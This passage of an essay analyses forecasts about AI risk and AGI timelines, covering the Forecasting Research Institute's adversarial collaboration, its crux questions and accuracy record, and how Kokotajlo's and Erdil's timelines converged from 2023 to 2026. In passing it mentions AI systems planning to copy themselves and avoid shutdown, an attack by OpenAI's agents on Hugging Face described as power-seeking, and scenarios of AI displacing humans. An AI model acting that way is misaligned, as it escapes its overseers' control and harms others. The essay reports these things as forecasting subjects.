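The same arithmetic can expose a mistake in a single person's forecast. One sceptic told a partner on a call that there was maybe a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the sceptic's forecast, and that the change would almost certainly be upwards. But anyone who expects their forecast to rise should already have a higher one. The sceptic noticed this and multiplied the forecast by ten.

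### What the best questions were worth

The Institute measures how well a question would reduce a disagreement by its *value of discrimination*:

gap now − [*m* × gap if yes + (1 − *m*) × gap if no]

Here *m* is the probability of a yes given by the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which is 39% for A and B. The Institute measures the gap by how much each person's score would improve if they adopted the other's forecast and the other was right, rather than in percentage points. On this scale, the difference between 0.1% and 1% counts for more than the difference between 20% and 21%. The proof still holds, because averaging two pairs of forecasts can't increase this kind of gap. If two people agree on the probability of a yes, the value of discrimination is zero or negative.

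The café question would eliminate 100% of the disagreement between A and B, while the best question in the project was expected to eliminate about 5%. That question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

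Rosenberg and colleagues describe a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake gave a 0.2% chance of catastrophe and Yael 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR reported these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, so the gap would widen. If it didn't, Yael would go down to 19.4%. Blake thought the finding 15% likely and Yael 31.5%, which gives a compromise of 22%. At that probability, the expected gap is only about one point smaller than the current one.

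That one point depends entirely on their disagreement about how likely the finding is. If Blake had also said 31.5%, the expected gap would not have changed. Most of the convergence would come from the concerned participants gradually becoming less worried as nothing happened.

The Institute also measured how much one person would learn from an answer, as a share of what they would learn from a crystal ball that revealed whether AI would cause a catastrophe. In the invented example, A and B would each learn about 26% as much from the café's fate as from a crystal ball about AGI. Among the real participants, even the answer to each person's own best question would provide only about 5% of the crystal ball's information for the median concerned participant and 10% for the median sceptic.

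Learning the answers to some popular questions wouldn't have changed the median forecast in either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 and whether the government would require companies to test AI before release. Some participants pointed out that the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. Growth may still be a good crux for timelines, but spending half an hour of an interview on it may not explain why one guest is more frightened than the other.

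Each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics wanted to know whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the concerned group wanted to know whether five named safety researchers would become less worried. If most of those researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. In expectation, learning the answer to this question would leave the two groups further apart.

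Podcasts can already show roughly where people disagree. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to map the arguments about AI that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. The disagreements were mostly about causes and predictions rather than morals, as in the Institute's project. *Why They Disagree* presents its method as a way to get much of the same map without the months of work. That seems fair for the outline of the debate, but the recordings could not have shown that a much-discussed topic like growth had no value as a crux. The Institute had to ask people for their conditional probabilities to learn that.

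### How much of this was about timelines?

The two groups agreed that powerful AI was coming this century. They disagreed about what would follow and when, as their median forecasts show.

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, AI outperforms people at cognitive work in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
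| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes extinction or another very bad outcome before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| The same, between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| The same, between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |

The other very bad outcomes were the loss of half the population and a collapse in human wellbeing. Over the whole thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance of one of these outcomes, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. The groups were therefore much closer on whether AI would do terrible harm than on when it would.

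The sceptics gave a 90% chance of such powerful AI by 2100, yet expected people to stay in charge until 2450. They explained that the last few per cent of tasks might be important and hard to automate, as with self-driving cars. They also expected AI to be slow to gain physical abilities, and thought society might decide not to use it widely. Erdil and Barnett discussed similar obstacles. A listener who asked these sceptics only for the date of "AGI" might have grouped them with their opponents.

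The two groups' forecasts for economic growth didn't overlap. The highest figure from any sceptic was 11.2%, and the lowest from any concerned participant was 15%. No other question was as informative for the concerned group, but participants disagreed about what such high growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, for example because AI would have become so powerful. Eight thought it would make one less likely, because it would show that people had learned to control AI, and four thought it would make no difference. Settling the argument about growth might therefore leave the groups further apart on risk.

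Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to different ways of reasoning. Sceptics tended to list everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities. One concerned participant pointed out that their own side instead listed everything that would have to go right for humanity to survive. With four steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 6% chance of disaster and the second gives 94%. Two people could agree on every step and still reach very different forecasts because one assumes survival by default and the other assumes disaster.

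The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article about the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Its subtitle mentions only the limits of adversarial collaboration, whereas the 2024 report's subtitle referred to its "potential and pitfalls".

### Who has been right so far?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four that tracked AI progress, and both groups had underestimated that progress on all four. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

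| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less wrong all four times. If the results were independent, someone who had trusted the groups equally should now trust the experts about 65 times as much on AI progress. But all four results depended on how fast language models improved. If they count as a single piece of evidence, the factor is between two and four.

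Experts may also simply be optimistic about progress in their own field. Climate experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. AI experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but they were closer to the truth than the superforecasters were.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, though it didn't beat extending the trend. That improvement is a good reason to prefer the median of many forecasts to a date from the podcast guest who sounds most sensible.

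The Institute hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whom to trust about 2100, but it found no significant relationship between people's accuracy and how worried they were about the long run.

One question from the 2023 collaboration has also been answered yes, and it illustrates the difficulty. Participants forecast whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the remaining Millennium Prize problems. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 meets the condition. AI has improved faster than either group expected, yet the sceptics, who worried less about AI, made the more accurate forecast on this question.

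The participants had also forecast how their views would change if AI solved such a problem. The median concerned participant would put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics' median would barely change. It is hard to believe that the concerned participants really became less worried in September. They had spent no more than ten minutes on each of these forecasts and may not have thought through how they would react to such a surprise. Similarly, concerned participants often said that new AI policies wouldn't change their forecasts much, but three of them lowered their forecasts during the project partly for that sort of reason.

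### What a precise question leaves out

Most of the questions resolve too late to help anyone decide what to do now. After three years, the Institute had answers to fewer than a quarter of the tournament's questions, and the next group resolves in 2030. If Kokotajlo is right, AGI may already have arrived by then. In the meantime, researchers can ask the same people the same questions repeatedly and see whose answers change. In 2025 the Institute announced that it was setting up an expert panel on AI progress for this purpose. Such a panel can show which way expert opinion is shifting, but not whether it is becoming more accurate.

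A question can also resolve clearly without settling whether AGI exists. In the tournament, participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The Institute needed somebody to decide, but Bostrom could disagree with most other people about what counts as AGI. By February 2026, *Nature* had already published an argument that AGI was here, so 1% looks very low.

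Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has a widely cited question about when the first general AI system will be announced. One of its conditions is that the AI can control robotic equipment well enough to assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari. An AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do but couldn't assemble the model wouldn't count. The forecast date therefore depends partly on progress in robotics, and a guest who quotes it as the date for AGI should say so.

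The definition of catastrophe caused similar trouble. In a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he otherwise roughly shared the concerned group's views, but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, so the focus on extinction might be misleading. He also asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people chose to follow the advice of AI systems that truly served their interests. Two participants might have expected the same future but disagreed about whether it counted as displacement.

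Another question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it showed "power-seeking behaviour", which included hacking on its own initiative. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like the kind of behaviour the Institute had in mind. But if the developers fix the system and keep using it, the question resolves as no, even though the behaviour might be more important than how they responded to it.

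Finally, a number may not show the reasons for it. If METR had found the dangerous abilities, some concerned participants would have become more worried because AI was advancing so fast, and others less worried because the tests were evidently working. Their median forecast would still have been 25%, which could suggest that they considered the finding unimportant.

The numbers can also be unstable. The Institute twice asked participants about a scenario in which AI causes two disasters, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the chance of existential catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour's thought, the median was 17%, lower than the estimate for a future without the disasters. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Somebody who saw only the median would miss how confused the group was, just as a listener who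 hears only Ord's 2038 would miss how wide his range is.

People explain such things better in conversation. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Luisa Rodriguez spent more than 40 minutes of a long interview with the Institute's research director on the collaboration, its cruxes and the participants' different worldviews. Readers who find a long table of conditional probabilities hard to follow may get more from the interview.

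### What AI forecasters could add

Some of these problems arose because the participants had little time. They and the Institute's staff thought of about 250 possible cruxes. Forecasting them all at ten minutes each would have taken one person about 42 hours, more than the median concerned participant spent on the whole project, so the Institute asked for forecasts on only a small fraction. It also didn't ask how people would react if several cruxes came true together. Even taken two at a time, 250 cruxes make more than 31,000 combinations.

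An AI could work through a list like that quickly, whereas a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks to study a single problem. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote in November that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. The strongest are specialised systems built by start-ups, and he put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind.

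Finding a crux, however, requires conditional forecasts, such as how likely AGI is by 2035 *if* an AI can run a café. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters, though they would not guess how it compared with the average smart person. They are working on a better test. Until it is ready, an AI's success in forecasting elections is not a good reason to trust its forecasts about cruxes.

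Conditional questions are hard to score because the condition often never comes true, and the answers are easy to misread. Suppose forecasters say that catastrophe is more likely if the government passes strict AI laws. They may think the laws would do harm, or they may expect governments to pass such laws only after something frightening has happened. Two people looking for a crux want a forecast that includes everything they would infer from the laws having passed, but a minister deciding whether to pass them needs to know only the laws' effects.

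Alexander describes how AI might separate the two. A forecaster could estimate what would happen under every combination of the relevant circumstances, then compare cases that differ only in whether the laws pass. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, too many for a person but manageable for an AI. Nobody can rerun history to check the answers, so the Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. The real world is harder to predict than the game, but the tests should at least show how much worse AI does on questions about causes than on ordinary ones.

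Forecasts of AI progress may be the least reliable. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI announced a solution within months. Most questions about AI depend on the same underlying pace, so misjudging it once could excuse many wrong forecasts in a single year, but repeating the error every year is harder to excuse. Anyone who asks an AI for a timeline should probably assume that the true date is somewhat earlier, though nobody knows by how much.

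Even a perfect AI forecaster couldn't show a host what would change Erdil's mind. It could estimate how likely an event is and what the event should imply, but a crux between two people depends on what they believe, including their mistaken beliefs. An AI could search everything both guests have published and suggest events on which they seem to disagree. The host would still have to ask each guest how likely they think an event is, and what they would forecast if it happened and if it didn't.

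## Did argument or events narrow the gap between two forecasters from 2023 to 2026?

Kokotajlo and Erdil have argued about AGI timelines since 2023, with each other and with other people, in writing, in interviews and face to face. The dates they predict are now much closer together. Both have kept giving forecasts, so we can look for signs of whether arguments or AI progress changed their views.

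### Three years of estimates

The table starts with the written dialogue that Cotra and colleagues held in November 2023 and ends with Patel's November 2026 episode. In between, Erdil gave one date to Barnett on Epoch AI's podcast and another on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project has started to revise his forecasts about once a quarter. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives his median for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

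| Date | Forecaster | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Kokotajlo | When could AI replace 99% of current fully remote jobs? | 4 years (2027) |
| November 2023 | Erdil | The same | 40 years (2063) |
| March 2025 | Erdil | When could AI do any job that people could in principle do remotely? | "maybe 30 years" (2055) |
| April 2025 | Erdil | When could AI step into a remote job and do literally everything? | around 2045 |
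| May 2025 | Kokotajlo | When will something like *AI 2027* happen? | 2028 |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | When will "strong AGI" arrive? | 2030 |
| About the start of 2026 | Kokotajlo | When will there be an Automated Coder? | late 2029 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | The same | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | When will AI fully automate AI research and development? | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | When will AI fully automate AI research? | slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
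| November 2026 | Erdil | When will "full automation" come? | 2040 |

The two men answered the same question only in 2023. An Automated Coder would be less capable than strong AGI, and Erdil's "full automation" may include physical work, which the 2023 question left out. Erdil's answers to Barnett and Patel in the spring of 2025 also differ by ten years, although the questions were nearly identical. That difference is larger than the eight years his date had moved since the dialogue. Someone who heard only the second interview might have concluded that something dramatic had changed his mind.

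With that warning, the gap was 36 years in 2023, between 17 and 27 years in the spring of 2025, depending on which of Erdil's dates we use, and 13 years in 2026. All of the narrowing came from Erdil, whose date moved 23 years earlier. Kokotajlo's date moved a few years later and then returned to 2027.

Measured as a ratio, the gap has not narrowed. In 2023 Erdil expected to wait ten times as long as Kokotajlo, and in November 2026 he expected to wait about 14 times as long. But this ratio rises as the earlier date approaches, even if neither forecast changes. If both men had kept their 2023 dates, it would have risen to 37.

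A fairer comparison uses the chances they gave to events within a few years. In the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 and Erdil gave 6%, so their odds differed by a factor of about 16. In November 2026, Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance of a *software-only singularity* within three years, and put Kokotajlo's figure at over 50%. The term means a rapid acceleration of AI progress from better algorithms while the stock of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. If Kokotajlo's figure is only just over 50%, their odds now differ by a factor of between 4 and 9, so on this measure they have moved closer.

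### How much evidence did the revisions take?

Moving Erdil's date by 23 years took less evidence than it might seem, because his forecast was so spread out. In 2023 he gave a one-in-three chance that automating remote jobs would take more than 75 years, and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175. When a forecaster puts so little probability on each decade, a modest change in those probabilities moves the median a long way.

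By his own account, Erdil in 2023 gave at least a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by late 2036. He gave 6% to AGI by 2027, and it has not arrived yet. Without that 6%, at least a fifth of his remaining probability fell before 2040. He now gives a 50% chance of arrival before 2040. Going from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds by four, so the evidence he has seen since 2023 needed to favour an early arrival by at most four to one.

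Kokotajlo's date looks as if it has barely changed, but he has needed about as much evidence. Around the time of the dialogue, he gave AGI a 15% chance of arriving in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, 10% in 2027, 5% in each of 2028 and 2029, and less in every later year. If he had then learned only that AGI had not arrived, by the end of 2025 he would have ruled out 30% of his original probability, and the midpoint of the remaining 70% would have been the end of 2029. That almost exactly matches his actual forecasts. He told Rodriguez in 2025 that his median was 2029, and his first published date for an Automated Coder was late 2029.

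By the end of 2026, the same arithmetic would put his median in 2033 and give 2027 an 18% chance. Instead, he thinks 2027 is slightly more likely than not. Those odds are at least four and a half times as high, though some of the difference may come from a change in the question, since AI could automate AI research before it can do everything else.

The years without AGI also count in Erdil's favour. In his breakdown, Kokotajlo gave AGI a 45% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and Erdil can't have given it more than 6%. On this evidence alone, someone who trusted them equally in 2023 should now trust Erdil about 1.7 times as much as Kokotajlo.

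### What each man says moved him

In March 2025, Erdil told Barnett that in the dialogue he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics. He had expected an AI capable of winning gold at the Olympiad to take perhaps twice as long as now seemed likely. He had also underestimated how much money the AI companies would make. In the dialogue, he had described a typical future in which a leading company might earn about $30 billion a year by 2033. In 2025 he remembered the figure as $30 billion or $100 billion, and he thought companies would reach it by 2028 or 2029.

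The revenue had influenced him more than the mathematics had. He had expected growth to slow as the companies got bigger, but he thought OpenAI would earn about $12 billion in 2025, three times its 2024 revenue, which was itself perhaps three times its 2023 revenue. He called revenue a much more objective measure than skill at mathematics, which he considered basically irrelevant. This makes sense given his view that mathematics is a small part of the economy, while customers pay for AI only if it does something they need.

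Yet his forecast for remote jobs fell only from 40 years to 30. In a comment under the dialogue, he explained that mathematics and revenue had moved two or three times as fast as he expected, but that agency and coherence over long tasks were still roughly on trend. Those abilities mattered more to him, so he didn't cut his forecast by a factor of two or three. If he had, it would have been 13 to 20 years, or about 2038 to 2045. Both dates he has given since, 2045 and 2040, are in that range.

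Kokotajlo also credits events and measurements. Looking back on 2024, he wrote that AI had done better than he expected on tests of agency but that companies had released big new models more slowly, so his median was still 2027. He later pushed it to a later date, mainly because his team had improved its forecasting model. In early 2026 he moved his date for an Automated Coder more than a year earlier, partly because of a new version of METR's measurements of task length. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the team's timelines had become slightly shorter and that better evidence had made it somewhat more confident in them. Its title mentions "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up people's work, and revenue, the measure that had moved Erdil most.

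### Should Erdil have "updated all the way"?

After Erdil reviewed his predictions, Barnett asked whether he had ever moved to significantly longer timelines in the past three years. Barnett said that if every revision had shortened them, the pattern seemed predictable, so perhaps Erdil should "update all the way" and adopt Barnett's timelines, or even Kokotajlo's. Erdil answered that he didn't think Kokotajlo's timelines were right and wasn't sure he had revised his own often enough to show a bias.

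He was right about the second point. By then he had described two revisions, from an early guess of 200 years for explosive growth to 40 years for remote jobs, and then from 40 to 30. If a sensible forecast is equally likely to move in either direction, two revisions will go the same way half the time. Counting 2045 and 2040 as two more revisions, he has now made four in the same direction, which would happen one time in eight. That is suggestive, but many careful forecasters would have a similar streak.

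Barnett's challenge rests on the same principle that led a sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project to multiply a forecast by ten. Your current probability for an event must equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have later. Because this rule constrains only the average, you can still know which way you will probably move.

Suppose Erdil gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2063. He also thinks there is a 10% chance each year that scaling up AI will visibly stop working, which would cut his forecast to 15%. For the average to stay at 50%, he must go up to about 54% after a year in which scaling keeps working:

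0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 53.9% ≈ 50%

So he can be 90% sure in January that by December he will think AGI is closer, and still have no reason to change his forecast now, because the small change he expects balances the unlikely but large change in the other direction. If the chance of failure stays the same each year, there is a 59% chance that he will think AGI is closer after each of the next five years. This fits what Erdil believed in 2023, when he gave the compute-based view about an even chance of being right and saw no other clear path to AGI.

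He would be making a mistake if he expected the steps to add up to a net change in his forecast. For example, if he had thought in March 2025 that revenue would probably keep beating his expectations, and that no bad news was likely to offset it, he should have immediately raised his revenue forecast and any forecasts that depended on it.

The rule doesn't apply to medians. Kokotajlo's breakdown implied a 70% chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2025, and in that case his median would move later unless he also saw evidence that AGI would come sooner. He could have predicted this shift in 2023 without having a reason to name a later year then.

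A run of revisions in one direction also looks worse in hindsight than it should. If AGI arrives in 2030, everyone who started with a much later date will have had to keep moving it earlier, including people who reasoned well from what they knew.

Even a forecaster who really is biased can't tell from the direction of past revisions how much further to revise. Erdil's median date moved from 2063 to 2055 in 16 months, or six years earlier per year. If he had projected that trend forward, his median would have matched the current year in 2029. Kokotajlo's date moved from 2027 to 2030 between November 2023 and November 2025. Because it was receding faster than time was passing, he would have concluded by the same method that AGI will never arrive.

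Barnett still had a good point, because Erdil had just listed two measures on which his habit of expecting unforeseen delays had misled him in the same direction. It might have been better to ask Erdil whether he expected agency to surprise him in the same way than to ask "will you update all the way?" His prediction that AI will be able to beat any game on Steam by 2027 suggests that agency did surprise him.

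### Did either man credit the other?

Neither Kokotajlo nor Erdil attributes any of these revisions to the other's arguments. In the 2023 dialogue, Erdil did name an event that would bring his timelines closer to Cotra's, which was seeing an AI transfer its skills to a very different kind of video game.

Kokotajlo's clearest concession in the dialogue was to Cotra. She had argued that turning an impressive model into a useful product takes a lot of tedious work, and that companies hadn't pursued AGI as aggressively as some people expected. He replied, "you are right about this, and I was wrong". For three years he had assumed that at least one company would take the fastest route, and he now saw that he had underestimated how long plans take. Even on this point, he seems to have changed his mind in large part because of how the companies had behaved. He thought it justified adding only a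 few years to his timeline, and found it very implausible that he should add 15.

Cotra later described how an argument and events together changed her view. Sceptics, including Narayanan and Kapoor of the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, had told her that AI would take much longer to affect the world because people wouldn't use anything so unreliable. She had been fairly dismissive of this, but took it more seriously after noticing that she still used web search far more than AI, and that friends who worked on their own got much more out of coding agents than the big AI companies did. She told Kokotajlo that if she had also seen the AI personal assistants she was expecting, her timelines would be the same as his. Without the sceptics' argument, she might not have known how to interpret the lack of such assistants.

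Published models can also change forecasters' minds. Before the dialogue, Cotra and Kokotajlo had disagreed about how much AI would speed up AI research before AGI arrived. According to Kokotajlo, that disagreement disappeared once she considered a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. A host can also be more open to persuasion than his guests, as Patel was. He attributed his new belief that superintelligence is coming soon partly to his debates.

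Kokotajlo has since repeated the dialogue's last exercise several times with other people. They told him that having to write out the future they considered typical was more valuable than discussing their views, so he mostly dropped the discussion.

In that exercise, each participant gave the chance of AGI by 2027 that they would see at each stage of a short story, if it came true:

| Stage and its date in the story | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
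|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A better model can use a mouse and keyboard (early 2024) | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. People rave about an assistant that works in the background (mid-2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A bigger model plays some video games decently at the first attempt (early 2025) | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions treat AI as a co-worker, and researchers at AI companies are said to be twice as productive (mid-2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
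| 5. AI does basically all the AI research at one company (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Kokotajlo and Erdil roughly agreed about the strength of the evidence up to the fourth stage. Reaching that stage would multiply Kokotajlo's odds by 9 and Erdil's by almost 7. But because they started so far apart, these similar updates would widen the gap between their probabilities from 44 percentage points to 60.

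A few years later, Kokotajlo judged that the world had reached roughly stage four, some months late. If Erdil agreed, we might expect his estimate to be near 30%. In November 2026 he gave 10% to 20%, but that was for a software-only singularity, which is a more specific event than AGI. The participants had also noticed during the exercise that the stages were too vague for anyone to be sure when they had happened. So the lower estimate doesn't show that he moved less than he said he would.

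Erdil's jump at the fifth stage surprised Cotra. She asked why someone with such long timelines would be so sure of AGI just because AI was doing the research. He explained that he had pictured an AI that could do basically all the work of running a laboratory. If the AI did only the research, he said, he would move up slightly from 30%, or perhaps not at all.

### What they still disagreed about in November 2026

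That answer comes close to what Erdil told Patel three years later. He said he differed from Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly in how much they believed in a software-only singularity. In the scenario he described, companies have a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of data, apart from what AI itself generates. Better AIs use the pool much more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better AIs. This loop continues until efficiency has improved by many orders of magnitude, so the world gets something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify much confidence that this will happen.

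The size of the claim helps explain his caution. In 2023 he estimated that better algorithms were worth about one doubling of computing power a year. At that rate, ten years of software progress would make the same chips about a thousand times as productive. The loop would have to produce that gain in half a year, without extra chips for experiments. He distrusts arguments with wild conclusions, and in the dialogue he wrote that he would partly defer to the market even when he had his own model, because the model had a good chance of being wrong.

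Kokotajlo was already defending this idea in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI. He thought his team could work about ten times as fast if it had AI engineers that thought at ten times human speed. More chips would not arrive any sooner, but he didn't think that would prevent a "software singularity". He believed plenty of easy improvements remained, and that AI could then quickly reach the hard ones that would take human scientists decades.

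In 2026 Kokotajlo told Patel that as progress accelerated, weaknesses such as needing too much data would "melt away relatively quickly". Erdil's older worry that AI can't transfer its skills to unfamiliar tasks therefore concerns Kokotajlo less, because he expects AI researchers to solve the problem. Erdil could see the same weakness as a reason to expect AI researchers to disappoint.

They also treat unexpected delays differently. In 2023, Erdil thought that Kokotajlo's forecast left very little room for them. Erdil would multiply a timeline to allow for delays, whereas Kokotajlo would add about three years. Kokotajlo reasoned that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but that this is no reason to adjust a trend line, just as nobody assumes that decades of steady improvement in computer chips will suddenly continue at half speed. He did double his shortest scenarios,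 and said this was partly how he had arrived at 2027. Both methods are reasonable for some forecasts, but a software-only singularity has never happened, so neither man has a trend line for it.

Kokotajlo's forecast requires AI to automate AI research and progress to then take off. If he gives the first an 80% chance of happening by late 2029, he must give the second more than a 62% chance for the total to exceed 50%. Erdil's 10% to 20% is harder to divide. If "full automation" includes AI research and he expects both at about the same time, he gives automated research less than a 50% chance by late 2029, so he must think a takeoff would follow at least 20% to 40% of the time. If he gives automated research only a 25% chance, that rises to between 40% and 80%, and he may be about as confident in the feedback loop as Kokotajlo is. But if he thinks AI will automate research long before it automates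 the rest of the economy, he may be very sceptical of the loop. A host could find out by asking, "If AI could do all AI research tomorrow, how likely would a takeoff be?"

Patel got less of a debate than he had expected, and his summary helps explain why. He reports that both men thought their odds did not differ hugely, and that either figure was high enough that civilisation needed a sensible plan. They also agreed that America should stop antagonising China if it might need a global treaty on superintelligence.

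That is easy to understand if preparing means giving up little compared with what a disaster could destroy. Suppose a plan requires giving up 1% of everything we value and would prevent the loss of 20% of it in a software-only singularity. The plan is worthwhile if the chance of such a singularity is above 5%, and Erdil's and Kokotajlo's estimates are both higher than that. A pause in AI development would require giving up more. If it required giving up 6% and prevented the same loss, it would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 30%, which is between their estimates.

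Erdil did think it was too early to pause, but perhaps for a different reason. The episode's subtitle is "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake", a political argument that someone with short timelines could also accept. The two men also disagreed about how well AIs that far outnumber and outthink people would treat us, and about how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice. Agreeing on dates might not settle either question.

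Most of the episode was about subjects like these. Patel called it a discussion of what to do next, and the opening chapter on superintelligence lasts less than five minutes in a recording of well over 80. Two people can sound much closer when they mostly discuss a question on which their different forecasts lead to the same advice.

Erdil and Kokotajlo may also have settled some misunderstandings before they met on Patel's podcast. In September, Patel announced that Jane Street would bring both men together in San Francisco in October, along with Ryan Greenblatt and Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, with Ron Minsky as host. Jane Street had held a debate in 2011 between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson on whether AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, and it presented the new panel as a return to that question. There seems to be no public record of what the panellists said, but one could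 show whether Erdil and Kokotajlo had already found their main disagreement or changed their odds a few weeks before the podcast.

### What can one pair show?

Kokotajlo and Erdil took part in the 2023 dialogue because they disagreed strongly. Forecasters paired for this reason tend to give closer answers later, even if neither learns anything, because extreme answers are partly due to chance. Erdil's two answers in the spring of 2025 suggest that chance can move his date by about a decade. The original gap of 36 years was therefore likely to narrow.

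Both forecasters had also changed jobs by November 2026. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI, and Erdil had moved from Epoch to Google DeepMind, where he could presumably see evidence that he can't discuss on a podcast. Some of his revision may come from that evidence.

Nor do we know what they would have thought if they had never spoken. The best available comparison is with other people who watched the same events. In a comment on the dialogue, a reader who had started with somewhat shorter timelines than Cotra's wrote that he had moved about halfway from hers to Kokotajlo's. When asked why, he mostly credited faster progress on benchmarks and OpenAI's new reasoning models. Cotra moved for similar reasons, and also began to defer to engineers who used AI more than she did. Wiblin's timeline also became shorter in 2026. All three moved in the same direction as Erdil without having spent three years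 arguing with Kokotajlo, so events are enough to explain most of the change in the gap.
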